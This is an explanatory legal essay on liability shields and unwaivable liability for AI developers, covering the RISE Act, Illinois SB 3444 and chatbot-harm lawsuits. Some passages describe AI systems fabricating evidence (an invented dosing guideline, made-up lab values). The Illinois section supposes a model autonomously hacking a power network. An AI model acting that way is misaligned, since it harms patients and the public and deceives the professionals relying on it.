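# Safe harbours and liability shields for AI developers, compared with liability that cannot be waived

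## How harm from AI leads to a lawsuit, and how a statute can change who pays

Liability law determines who pays when one party's activity harms another. When the activity involves artificial intelligence, those who may have to pay include the developer (the firm that trains an AI model or system, or controls its design) and the deployer (a firm or person that uses a developer's system, in its own work or in a product for others). Their insurers may also have to pay. The victim bears any loss that nobody else pays for. In the United States the rules come mostly from tort law, the state law of civil wrongs, which judges developed over more than a century of disputes about machines, medicines and accidents.

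Legislators in the United States and the European Union have started to change liability rules for AI, in opposite directions. Some laws and bills protect developers from damages claims when other people's use of their systems leads to harm, usually on condition that the developer tests its model, discloses information about it or obtains a certificate. Others make the developer liable and void any contract that removes that liability. Understanding either kind requires knowing the rules that apply when a legislature does nothing.

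### A patient, a clinic and two software firms

Suppose a frontier developer (a firm that trains some of the most capable models of its time) licenses a general-purpose model to a small company. The company adds its own instructions, connects the model to medical records and sells clinics a tool that recommends drug doses. A doctor enters a patient's details, the tool recommends a dose several times too high, the doctor prescribes it, and the patient's kidneys fail.

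The small company and the clinic are both deployers. Their use of the model is called downstream use, which means any use of a model by someone other than its developer. Because the small company also controls the tool's design, a statute may treat it as a developer too. The patient has dealt only with the clinic.

Two suits already filed resemble the clinic case. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor alleges bad medical advice from ChatGPT led him to put off treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that parents allege the chatbot drew up a schedule for tapering the anti-seizure drug that kept their daughter alive. Both suits concern advice that came directly from the developer's own product. The clinic case is harder because three businesses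 contributed to the dose and each can blame the other two.

The patient's most familiar claim is negligence, which covers carelessness. She must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable firm or doctor would have taken, that this failure caused her injury, and that a court can compensate the loss. The doctor's duty is easy to prove, but the developer's is arguable. Florida courts find a duty where an activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and the defendant is in a position to control that risk. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida found that a complaint over a teenager's suicide met this test because the defendants had released the chatbot to the public. The developer in the clinic case would answer that it had no control over how the small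 company tested the dosing tool or how the doctor used the number.

In a product liability claim, the patient must prove that the product was defective when it left the defendant's control and that the defect caused her injury. The defect may be a manufacturing flaw in a single unit, a flaw in the design of the whole product line, or a missing or inadequate warning.

Strict liability means liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. American courts apply it to commercial makers and sellers of defective products. In cases about design or warnings, however, many courts ask about foreseeable risks and reasonable alternatives, which makes the test similar to negligence. The victim need not have bought the product. Florida's Supreme Court, for example, extended strict product liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976. Courts also impose strict liability for a few abnormally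 dangerous activities, such as blasting, even when there is no defect.

The patient would find it hard to prove a claim under any of these rules. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* says defect and causation are hard to show because AI systems are opaque and tend to change after release, and because many firms are involved in the supply chain. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) adds another difficulty, which is that claimants alleging a design defect often have to identify a feasible alternative design. It cites an April 2025 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that developers do not know precisely why a generative system makes the choices it does.

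That difficulty is smaller than it may seem, because the patient's expert could point to a missing check that would have rejected any dose outside the safe range, without explaining how the model works internally. But the small company was the firm that would be expected to add that check, so the argument helps the patient more against the small company than against the developer.

When several defendants are liable, joint and several liability lets the victim collect the full damages from any one of them and leaves the defendants to divide the cost among themselves. Many states have limited this rule so that a defendant pays only its own percentage of fault. The change matters most when one defendant has no money, because the victim then loses that defendant's share instead of collecting it from the others.

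### What a contract can move, and what it cannot

The small company signed a licence with the developer and a separate contract with the clinic. Firms use four kinds of clause in such contracts to decide in advance who will bear a loss. In a disclaimer, the developer states that it does not promise that the model is accurate or fit for medical use. A cap limits how much the developer will pay, often to the fees the customer paid over some period. An indemnity clause requires one party to pay the other's legal losses. A forced-arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court and often bans class actions.

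Suppose the patient wins her full losses of $2 million from the developer. If the small company has given the developer an indemnity, the developer can recover that money from it. If she wins the $2 million from the small company instead, and the licence caps the developer's liability at $100,000 in fees, the small company must bear at least $1.9 million itself. Either way, most of the loss falls on the small company, which had less power to negotiate.

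None of these clauses binds the patient, because a contract binds only those who agree to it, and she agreed to nothing with the developer or the small company. Manufacturers could once defeat an injured person's claim by showing that they had not sold her the product, a defence called lack of privity. American courts abandoned this defence for negligence and defective product claims during the twentieth century. The patient may have signed the clinic's forms, but many courts refuse to enforce a term that releases a hospital from liability for careless treatment.

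Someone who uses a chatbot directly has less protection, because the developer's terms of service may cap the claim or send it to arbitration. Developers can also sue users. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that Elon Musk's company xAI had sued a South Carolina man over his alleged use of its chatbot Grok to make child sexual abuse material, while xAI itself faced suits alleging that the company was responsible.

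An indemnity protects a developer only to the extent that the firm giving it can pay. Character Technologies, the company in the Florida case, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors and serious revenue problems (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). A frontier developer that relies on an indemnity from such a company may have to pay the victim itself, if the victim still has a claim against the developer.

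### Forms of statutory protection

A legislature can take away a person's legal claim without that person's consent. A liability shield is any legal rule that removes or reduces a developer's duty to pay for harm. It is a safe harbour if the developer must meet stated conditions, such as testing or disclosure, to receive it. Any of the forms of shield below, from the strongest to the weakest, can come with or without conditions.

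Immunity bars the claim, whatever the claimant could prove about the defendant's care. Even if the patient obtained internal messages in which the developer's engineers discussed dosing errors and decided to ship anyway, her claim would still fail. Legislators usually add exceptions, such as for fraud or deliberate misconduct, and the breadth of those exceptions can matter as much as the immunity itself.

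A cap on damages lets an injured person sue but limits the award. It doesn't affect small claims, and it reduces awards most for the worst injuries. It also affects which cases reach court, because lawyers who work for a share of the award have less reason to take an expensive case when the cap is low.

An affirmative defence defeats the claim if the defendant pleads and proves it. The developer might have to prove, for example, that it followed a recognised safety standard when it built the model. If the evidence conflicts, the question may go to a jury. A statute can attach the same condition to an immunity or to an affirmative defence, so readers cannot tell from a bill's list of safety duties how strong its protection is.

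A rebuttable presumption is something the court assumes unless the other side disproves it, such as that the developer took reasonable care. In a negligence case this may add little, because the patient already has to prove carelessness. It matters more if the statute requires unusually strong evidence to disprove it. In a strict liability case a presumption of reasonable care is irrelevant, so to help the developer the statute would also have to presume that the product had no defect.

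The weakest shield protects the developer only against penalties that regulators or a state attorney general could impose. The patient's claim is unaffected, and she may be able to use the developer's compliance file as evidence.

These forms of protection also differ in when they take effect in a lawsuit, as a recent dispute over Section 230 shows. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for content that other people post. It is an immunity in the sense used here because it bars a claim however careless the service was. Lawyers also use "immunity" more narrowly, to mean a right not to face the lawsuit at all. A defendant with that right can usually appeal at once if a judge refuses to honour it.

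In August 2026 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided in *California v. Meta* that Section 230 gives no such right. The technology writer Mike Masnick wrote on Techdirt's *section 230* page that the ruling made the law merely a defence against liability, and argued that its real value had always been in ending bad cases as early as possible. Cope (2026) objected in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, a commentary for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, that online services would now find it harder to get suits dismissed early. Both writers advocate a strong Section 230, but their practical point also applies to AI. A developer that would eventually win may still settle if winning takes three years of document requests, so a shield that a judge can apply at the first hearing is worth more than one that depends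 on disputed facts.

### Waiver and immunity

Unwaivable liability is liability that no contract or terms of service can exclude or limit. One example is in the AI LEAD Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would make a developer's clause unenforceable if it took away a deployer's or user's rights, set where and how they could sue, or unreasonably limited liability.

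A shield and an anti-waiver rule affect different people, so one is not the reverse of the other. The state uses a shield to remove a claim, which can be a stranger's as easily as a customer's. An anti-waiver rule stops private parties from removing a claim by agreement. The patient never waived anything against the developer, so an anti-waiver rule gives her little that she did not already have. The small company gains a good deal, because it could ignore the $100,000 cap and seek a proper contribution from the developer. An immunity for the developer would hurt them both. The patient would lose one of her defendants, probably the richest, and the small company might have no one to share the damages with.

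A legislature can combine a safe harbour with liability that cannot be waived. A single statute could grant the safe harbour to developers that pass an audit and void every contractual cap on liability that other developers write. The legislature could also do neither, and leave tort law and bargaining to determine who bears the loss.

A statute worded to forbid only limits on the victim's rights may still allow indemnity clauses, because an indemnity leaves those rights intact and moves the cost afterwards. In that case, the developer could not avoid liability to the patient by contract, but it could still require the small company to reimburse it.

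### Where US law stands without a new statute

Strict liability for defects applies to products, but developers say they provide services. Moen (2026) reviewed chatbot-harm cases on court dockets in *ai chatbot lawsuits* and counted *Garcia* as the only substantive ruling so far. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking with chatbots that play fictional people on the app Character.AI. She named as defendants the app's maker, its two founders and Google, where the founders had previously worked on similar models. The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech barred all her claims and that the app was not a product.

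Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go forward in May 2025. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included having no age checks and no way to report a problem. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment.

The law professor Eric Goldman attacks the ruling in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argues that the line between the app and its ideas is illusory, because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does. The dosing tool supports his argument. A wrong number on a screen looks like information, which courts do not generally treat as a product, while the lack of a range check looks like a matter of design. The same overdose could be described either way, and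 a competent lawyer for the patient would plead it as a design problem.

*Garcia* also concerns the firm at the top of the chain. Under the Florida rule that the Middle District of Florida applied, a component supplier is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Judge Conway found that the complaint satisfied the rule as to Google because it alleged that Google had contributed technology to the chatbot's design and supplied computing services without which the product could not have existed. She added that similarity to technology Google had made public would not have been enough.

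Goldman reads this part of the ruling as a hint that any firm could face strict liability for letting others use its model in their products, and he warns that developers would respond by closing their models to outside companies. But the alleged facts were unusual. Google had employed the founders, built an earlier model with them and later paid $2.7 billion in a licensing deal. A frontier developer that sells standard access to thousands of customers can argue more convincingly that it took no part in designing a dosing tool, though that argument weakens if its engineers helped adapt the model for clinics.

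No higher court will review any of this in *Garcia*. Judge Conway refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025, and Moen records that the parties settled and ended the suit for good on 15 October 2026. Other trial courts may find her reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. As of 25 October 2026, Moen had found no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

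Other judges have split on the product question in cases about social media, some treating a platform as a service and others examining it feature by feature. OpenAI is contesting the question in California, where a state court coordinated twelve suits over ChatGPT in February 2026. The company describes ChatGPT there as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review. It made the same argument in October in a Florida federal court, where, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, it sought the dismissal of three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Even if OpenAI wins on this point, negligence claims could continue, because they do not require a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes a March 2026 verdict in which a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features,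 although it remained unsettled whether those features were products.

Section 230 is the other possible obstacle. It protects a service that carries someone else's content, but not content the service helped to create. Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that it would be no defence when ChatGPT creates the content in dispute. Reason, which quotes Cox, asks whether a developer is responsible for everything its model composes. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), however, notes that judges are increasingly reluctant to apply the protection to generative AI, at least when a defendant first asks for dismissal.

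*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) compares two rulings on fraudulent share promotions on Facebook and Instagram, issued by the same federal judge in California on the same day in March 2026. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and Section 230 defeated their claim. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text. The judge refused to apply Section 230, reasoning that the scammers had supplied the inspiration but Meta had created the language. According to Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, no court in the Ninth Circuit had previously let a claim proceed on the theory that a platform had created such an advertisement.

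In July a Delaware judge allowed a defamation claim over false statements by Google's chatbot to continue. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the decision rested on ordinary defamation precedents and left the novel questions about AI for later. These are all preliminary rulings by trial courts. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), an August survey by a law firm, still describes the treatment of generative AI under Section 230 as an issue of first impression. Under the reasoning in *Bouck*, though, the developer in the clinic case would get little help from Section 230, because its model generated the wrong dose rather than hosting something another person had posted.

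In June the judge nonetheless dismissed the *Bouck* plaintiffs' suit under a federal securities statute. They had argued that Meta made the false statements itself, which turned their state-law claim into the kind of securities case that the statute bars. This displacement of state law by federal law is called pre-emption, and Congress could use it in an AI statute to displace the patient's claim as well.

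## The RISE Act and immunity in exchange for disclosure

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, known as the RISE Act, would make AI developers immune from damages claims over errors their products make when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use them to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents describing how it built and evaluated the product and how it instructs the product to behave. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the bill on 12 June 2025 as S. 2081, and Congress has not passed it. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) described the bill as the first stand-alone one to pair a conditional liability shield with a transparency mandate.

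### Who and what the immunity covers

The protection applies only when a "learned professional" was using the product. This is an individual with specialised education, training, knowledge or skill whom a federal or state authority has licensed or otherwise authorised to practise. She must owe her clients a duty of care under professional standards and exercise "independent professional judgment when using tools", including AI products. Senator Lummis's office gave physicians, attorneys, engineers and financial advisers as examples in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). Most programmers would not qualify, because no authority licenses them.

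The words about independent judgment could describe the profession, in which case any practising doctor meets the test, or what this doctor did for this patient. On the second reading, a doctor who copied the tool's dose without thinking fails the test, and the developer loses its immunity. The first reading fits the bill better, though a patient's lawyer would argue for the second. The second would expose the developer to liability whenever the doctor was careless, and Lummis wants the doctor to answer in those cases.

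An "error" is an output, action, recommendation or material omission that is "false, misleading, fabricated, deceptive, or incomplete" in a way that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. It is also any failure to do something that the product expressly or implicitly represents itself as able to do. The overdose in the clinic case meets both parts of the definition. The first part is odd in a liability shield because foreseeable harm, which the injured person normally has to prove, here brings the error within the developer's protection. A developer relying on that part would have to argue that it could have foreseen the harm but was not reckless about it.

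"Developer" covers any firm that trains or modifies the product, controls its design, or sells it under its own name, even if another firm built the underlying technology. Both software firms in the clinic case are therefore developers, and each must meet the conditions separately. A hospital that adapts a tool with its own instructions might also be a developer. The bill does not specify how a hospital's immunity as a developer would fit with its liability as the doctor's employer.

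The immunity also applies to claims by people who never hired a professional. Suppose an engineer uses an AI tool to design a balcony for a client, the tool miscalculates the load, and the balcony falls on a passer-by. The developer is immune from the passer-by's claim because the engineer was serving a client and nothing in the Act limits the immunity to claims by that client.

### What the developer has to publish

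The developer must publicly release two documents before it deploys the product, and maintain them afterwards. The "model card" describes the product's training data sources, evaluation methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards against errors. It must follow industry standards and be at least as rigorous as the cards of "industry peers". The Act sets no other minimum, so one vague paragraph on training data would meet the requirement if every other firm did the same.

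The "model specification" is the developer's instructions that shape the product's behaviour across users. It includes the system prompt (hidden text that the model receives before the user's first question), any constitution or similar document that the developer used in training, and the developer's guidance to people who rated the model's answers. The small company in the clinic case would have to publish its prompts, which may be a large part of what it has built, and it could not write a proper model card unless the frontier developer had disclosed enough about the underlying model. VentureBeat expected engineers to start checking, before a system went live, that every upstream supplier had published its documents.

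The developer may redact the specification, but not the card, and only to protect trade secrets "unrelated to the safety" of the product. It must publish a written justification with each redaction. There is no exception for security, so a developer could not redact its instructions for refusing dangerous requests on the grounds that people might study them for loopholes.

The last condition is "clear and conspicuous documentation" for professionals that describes the product's known limitations, the ways it fails and the fields it is suitable for. A frontier developer has no dealings with the doctor in the clinic case. It might pass the documentation through the small company or post it on a website, and a court would have to decide whether that met the condition.

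No agency reviews these documents. A judge decides whether the developer met the conditions for immunity only if someone sues and the developer claims it. The judge can see at an early hearing that a model card exists, but may need expert evidence and the unredacted text to decide whether the card was as rigorous as those of other firms or whether a blacked-out passage was unrelated to safety. A developer could therefore spend a lot on lawyers before learning whether it is immune.

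### Late updates and claims that survive

A developer that does not publish the required documents before deploying a product gets no immunity for that product. After publishing, it has 30 days to update the documents whenever it deploys a new version or discovers "a new and material failure mode". If it misses that deadline, it loses immunity only where the failure to update proximately causes harm after the deadline. The bill's text requires this causal link, although VentureBeat reported that a developer loses immunity when it misses the deadline.

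Suppose the small company discovers on 1 March that its tool misreads one laboratory's kidney results, which gives it until 31 March to publish updated documents. The error injures one patient on 20 March. The company keeps its immunity against her unless she can show recklessness or another exception applies. A second patient suffers the same injury on 10 April, when the documents are still out of date. The company loses its immunity against her only if the missing update caused her injury, and it will point out that her doctor never read the documents.

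A ruling on medical devices might help the second patient. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (Xu, 2026) describes the California Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Himes v. Somatics* that a patient need not show that a stronger warning would have changed the doctor's decision. She can instead show that the doctor would have passed the warning on and that a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment. Courts might or might not read "proximately causes" in the RISE Act the same way.

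Even when a developer meets every disclosure requirement, the immunity does not cover recklessness (roughly, ignoring a serious risk that one knows about), wilful misconduct, fraud, knowing misrepresentation, or conduct outside a professional's use of the product. A developer that invented its test results, for example, could not rely on the model card in which it published them. Gross negligence is not among the exceptions, so a developer that left out a check any competent firm would have included could keep its immunity, provided its carelessness fell short of recklessness.

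The bill's pre-emption clause would bar any state-law claim against an immune developer over an error that arose from professional use. A developer that has not earned immunity, for example because it keeps its prompts secret, would face the same state tort law as before. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025) contrasted this with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the House had passed that year, which would have stopped states from regulating the design of AI systems as well as liability for them. Lummis's bill concerns only liability and does not affect applications such as self-driving cars. It also preserves unrelated immunities, so a developer that failed to qualify could still try to invoke Section 230.

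### Where the loss goes when the doctor relied on the tool

In *Navigating AI's Role in Medicine*, a 2024 Stanford Law School interview, the health-law scholar Michelle Mello and the computer scientist Neel Guha described how patients sue when a doctor acts on a wrong AI prediction. Patients bring a malpractice claim against the doctor for not catching the mistake and a product liability claim against the software's developer. The RISE Act would remove the product liability claim and leave the malpractice claim, which the doctor's insurer would defend and pay. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* notes that the doctor's employer is also a possible defendant.

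In the clinic case, the patient lost $2 million. Suppose a jury finds the doctor 60% at fault and the two software firms 40% between them. Under current law in a state with joint and several liability, the doctor's insurer might pay the whole sum and then recover $800,000 from the firms. Under the RISE Act, it could not recover that money, and it would presumably charge doctors more for cover.

In a state where each defendant pays only its own percentage, the result depends on whether the jury may still assign fault to an immune firm. States differ on this, and the bill does not settle it. If the jury may assign fault to the firm, the patient collects $1.2 million and bears the other $800,000 herself, even though her doctor was careless.

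Hospitals can try to protect themselves by contract. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reported Mello's advice that they use licensing contracts to make developers bear a fair share of liability. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a presentation from NSO, which provides malpractice insurance for nurses, likewise recommends negotiating an indemnity while buyers have more bargaining power. The RISE Act would make such agreements more valuable but less certain to be enforceable, because a developer could argue that a claim on its indemnity is still a state-law claim "for an error". The hospital would reply that it is suing over a broken promise.

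The patient is worst off if the doctor was not careless, because a doctor who took as much care as a reasonable practitioner in the same specialty owes nothing, however badly the patient fared. Xu's article illustrates the range of outcomes with two invented cases. In one, a hospital's language model recommends the full dose of the blood thinner apixaban for an 82-year-old who weighs 58 kilograms and has poor kidney function, citing a guideline that does not exist. The drug's prescribing information calls for half that dose when a patient meets two of three criteria, and this patient meets all three. A jury could well find the doctor careless for not checking, and the patient would then recover damages from the insurer.

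In the other case, a sepsis warning tool reports that a patient's lactate has risen from 2.1 to 3.8 over six hours. The doctor starts antibiotics and the patient develops a serious bowel infection. The tool had made up the laboratory values. If reasonable doctors on a busy ward accept such a summary without opening the underlying record, the doctor is not liable. The developer is immune. Unless the hospital was careless in choosing or supervising the tool, the patient recovers no damages and must rely on her own savings and health insurance.

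Her claim against the developer might also have failed under present law. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) found little case law on physical injuries from AI or other software and analysed 51 such cases. HLC's law firm outlook, *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, reported that no clear framework had emerged for claims against AI developers. The bill would therefore remove a claim of doubtful value, but in the sepsis case it may be her only one.

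### One model, two rules

Protection depends on who uses the model, so the same general-purpose model falls under different rules from one conversation to the next. Suppose a lawyer asks a frontier model how long a client has to sue, gets the wrong date and files too late. The developer is immune, and the client's claim is against the lawyer. Now suppose a tenant asks the model the same question about her own case and also files too late because of a wrong answer. No professional was involved, so the RISE Act does not protect the developer, which has to rely on ordinary tort law and its terms of service.

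Much use of AI falls outside the immunity because no professional is involved. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information. Nearly a third of those users had changed their medication because of what it told them. The paper also describes a study in which ChatGPT reported no interaction between the antiviral Paxlovid and the heart drug verapamil, a combination that can cause dangerously low blood pressure. The developer could have claimed the immunity if a doctor had relied on that answer in treating a patient, but not if the patient had asked ChatGPT at home.

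The developer often cannot tell whether a user is a learned professional. A doctor who opens a consumer chatbot between appointments still counts as one, and one set of published documents could secure the immunity for every such use. Other cases are hard to classify. A patient who used a chatbot may persuade a doctor to adopt its advice, though the doctor never used the product. Xu imagines a clinic whose chatbot rates patients' suicide risk and refers only those above a set threshold to a clinician. If the chatbot wrongly rates a suicidal patient as low risk, no professional reviews the result. A developer would have good reason to sell such a system through clinics and argue that the clinicians were its users.

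### The case for the bill

Lummis's office argues that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state rules discourage investment in AI for professional work. Lummis denies that the bill is "blanket immunity", saying it would require disclosure and leave professionals responsible for their advice.

The worry about uncertainty has independent support. In a Stanford HAI brief, Mello and Guha warn that excessive fear of liability can make health-care organisations too slow to adopt useful software, and note that older decision-support tools prevented injuries and malpractice claims. Medical Brief quotes Mello as saying that courts can resolve the legal issues, but that early inconsistency "elevates costs for everyone" who builds or adopts AI.

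This is a better argument for a clear rule than for immunity, since a rule making developers pay would be clear too. The bill also gives certainty mainly to developers. A hospital deciding whether to buy the dosing tool would have reason to hesitate, because it could not sue the firms that made it. But doctors may not be free to refuse such tools. Etkin and Joralemon point to legal scholars who expect that, as the tools improve, failing to consult one could become malpractice.

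Lummis's other argument is that an informed professional stands between the product and the client. American law already applies this idea to medicines through the learned intermediary doctrine. A drug manufacturer that adequately warns the prescribing doctor has no duty to warn the patient directly, because the doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risks. Etkin and Joralemon think the doctrine may already protect AI developers whose tools work behind a clinician. But the doctrine covers only claims of failure to warn. A patient can still claim that the product was badly designed, and the RISE Act would bar that claim too. The comparison with drugs is also weakened by the fact that a new drug must pass a regulator's review before any doctor can prescribe it. Many AI tools fall outside the oversight of the US Food and Drug Administration, according to a report co-written by Mello and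 described in Medical Brief.

### Whether professionals can check the product

Experiments give reason to doubt the bill's assumption that a professional who has read the documents can catch the errors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The results show that expertise reduces the effect of wrong suggestions without removing it, but they do not show how often radiologists go wrong with a real product, because the researchers invented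 the suggestions and set the error rate.

More disclosure may not help much. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that users defer more to an AI system as its output gets harder to verify. It also reports that explanations do not consistently reduce over-reliance and can increase trust in a wrong answer. Xu argues that when a model invents convincing evidence, the clinician is less able than the developer to detect it, which reverses the assumption behind the learned intermediary doctrine. In *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, Tschider (2025) expects that courts that rely on physicians' expertise will deny just compensation to more injured patients.

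A defender of the bill can reply that the doctor has to check the answer but need not understand the model. That is a good reply for the apixaban dose, which a doctor can compare with the label in a minute, and for a legal citation, which a lawyer can look up. It is much weaker for a mammogram or a summary of a long medical record, where checking the answer properly means repeating the work.

### Disclosure and testing

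The model card must describe how the developer evaluated its product, but the bill sets no minimum score and doesn't require anyone outside the company to confirm the results. A developer could publish a poor error rate and still be immune. California's SB 813, by contrast, would tie protection to private certification. The RISE Act also gives developers a reason not to search thoroughly for faults, because its documentation for professionals covers "known" limitations and the 30-day deadline for a fault starts running only when the developer discovers it.

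Defenders of the bill can reply that hospitals can refuse to buy a tool whose published record is poor, and that a doctor who relied on a tool for a purpose the documents warned against would struggle to defend that use in court. A developer that knew its product was dangerous and sold it anyway might also be reckless. The effect on developers depends on whether buyers read the documents and have a better product to choose, and the bill guarantees neither.

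Some people who worry about the most capable systems valued the disclosure more than the immunity. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the "AI 2027" scenario, advised Lummis's office on the draft and tentatively endorsed the bill, as Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* also reported. According to VentureBeat, its policy lead, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought 30 days could be too long in a crisis and that firms might redact too much. He also objected that a company could accept liability and keep its specification secret. A developer with little professional business would give up almost nothing by doing so.

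Congress could close that gap by requiring disclosure outright. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a model statute by the policy writer Dean Ball (2025), would require certain developers to publish a specification. These include developers with at least 25 million monthly users whose products minors may foreseeably use. The Act would allow redactions for cybersecurity and public safety, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the requirement. Developers would get no immunity from injury claims in return, though the statute would block some new state rules on AI development for three years.

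### The bill's prospects

The RISE Act has not advanced in Congress since its introduction. The American Institute of Physics's record, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, lists no co-sponsors and no action after the introduction. PolicySoup's legislative tracker, *RISE Act of 2025*, places the bill in the Senate Commerce Committee with no hearings. The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026) reported in August that no federal AI framework had left committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and anyone who revives it will have to replace its effective date, 1 December 2025, or explain why the immunity should apply retroactively to that date. Lummis will not be in the next Congress to reintroduce it, because she announced in December 2025 that she would not seek re-election, according to Roll Call's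 *Wyoming Sen. Cynthia Lummis will not run for reelection in 2026* (2025).

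## The Illinois bill to shield frontier developers from claims over mass harm

Illinois Senate bill SB 3444 would have protected developers when a frontier model contributed to a catastrophe, whereas the RISE Act would protect them when a licensed professional relies on a faulty answer. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, introduced the Illinois bill on 4 February 2026. Under its text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published two safety documents. The bill never left committee, and in July Illinois enacted a different law that leaves victims' claims intact.

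### Which models and which disasters

The bill defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computational operations or at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Neither figure measures what a model can do. A developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. Wired expected the definition to cover OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to PPC Land (2026).

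The bill defines a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a model caused or "materially enabled". The harm must also have come from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or something the model did with "no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime if a human had done it. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, listed the development of such a weapon as a critical harm in itself. Under the bill's text, though, a weapon that injures 40 people and does little property damage does not qualify.

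Many large disasters fall outside this definition. If criminals directed a model step by step to break into a power company's network, and the blackout caused $3 billion of damage, the ordinary law would apply to the developer because humans intervened throughout and nobody used a listed weapon. If the model had instead broken into the network by itself while carrying out some other task, the developer could claim the shield, even though the victims would have no human attacker to sue.

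Under the threshold of 100 victims, 99 people seriously injured by a careless developer's model could all sue, but a hundredth injury would bar everyone's claims. A developer facing 95 claims would have reason to look for more victims, and to argue that its own model had done something criminal. The bill does not specify whether the injuries must come from a single incident, or what happens to someone who wins damages before the hundredth victim comes forward.

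The bill could have affected only claims governed by Illinois law. A victim injured in Ohio who sued there would usually ask the court to apply Ohio law.

### Carelessness and recklessness

A negligent developer would keep its protection. Suppose a developer carelessly leaves a well-known biology test out of its safety checks and releases a model that helps a group make a pathogen that kills 300 people. The victims' families might prove negligence and still lose. A strict liability claim would fail too, because proving that a product is defective doesn't prove that its developer was reckless.

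To succeed, the families would have to show something closer to a danger that the developer knew about and ignored, for example through a test report that managers read before approving the release. Even then, the wording might cause them trouble, because the definition of critical harm includes harm that a model "materially enabled", but the exception applies only if the developer recklessly "caused" the harm. A developer could argue that it only enabled the deaths and that the attackers caused them. A court might well reject that argument, since the exception would then almost never apply in weapons cases.

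The bill does not assign the burden of proof. PPC Land reads it as requiring victims to prove intent or recklessness, but a court could instead treat the shield as an affirmative defence, and the developer would then have to prove that it had not been reckless. That would help the families considerably, because the company holds the evidence of what its managers knew.

In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said the bill was "setting the bar very low". She explained that the law does not usually consider the defendant's state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous. She also expected it to be very hard to prove that a developer had acted intentionally. Proof of recklessness would be enough, however, so the families' task is somewhat easier than her remark implies. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who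 has worked with legislators in other states on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because, he said, it would give developers almost total protection from claims over extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

A defender of the bill could answer that such claims were doubtful even without it. Courts are often reluctant to make a supplier pay for a stranger's deliberate crime, and no court had yet held a chatbot company liable for a death. This is a fair point about weapons, but it is weaker when the model acts alone, because then no criminal is involved.

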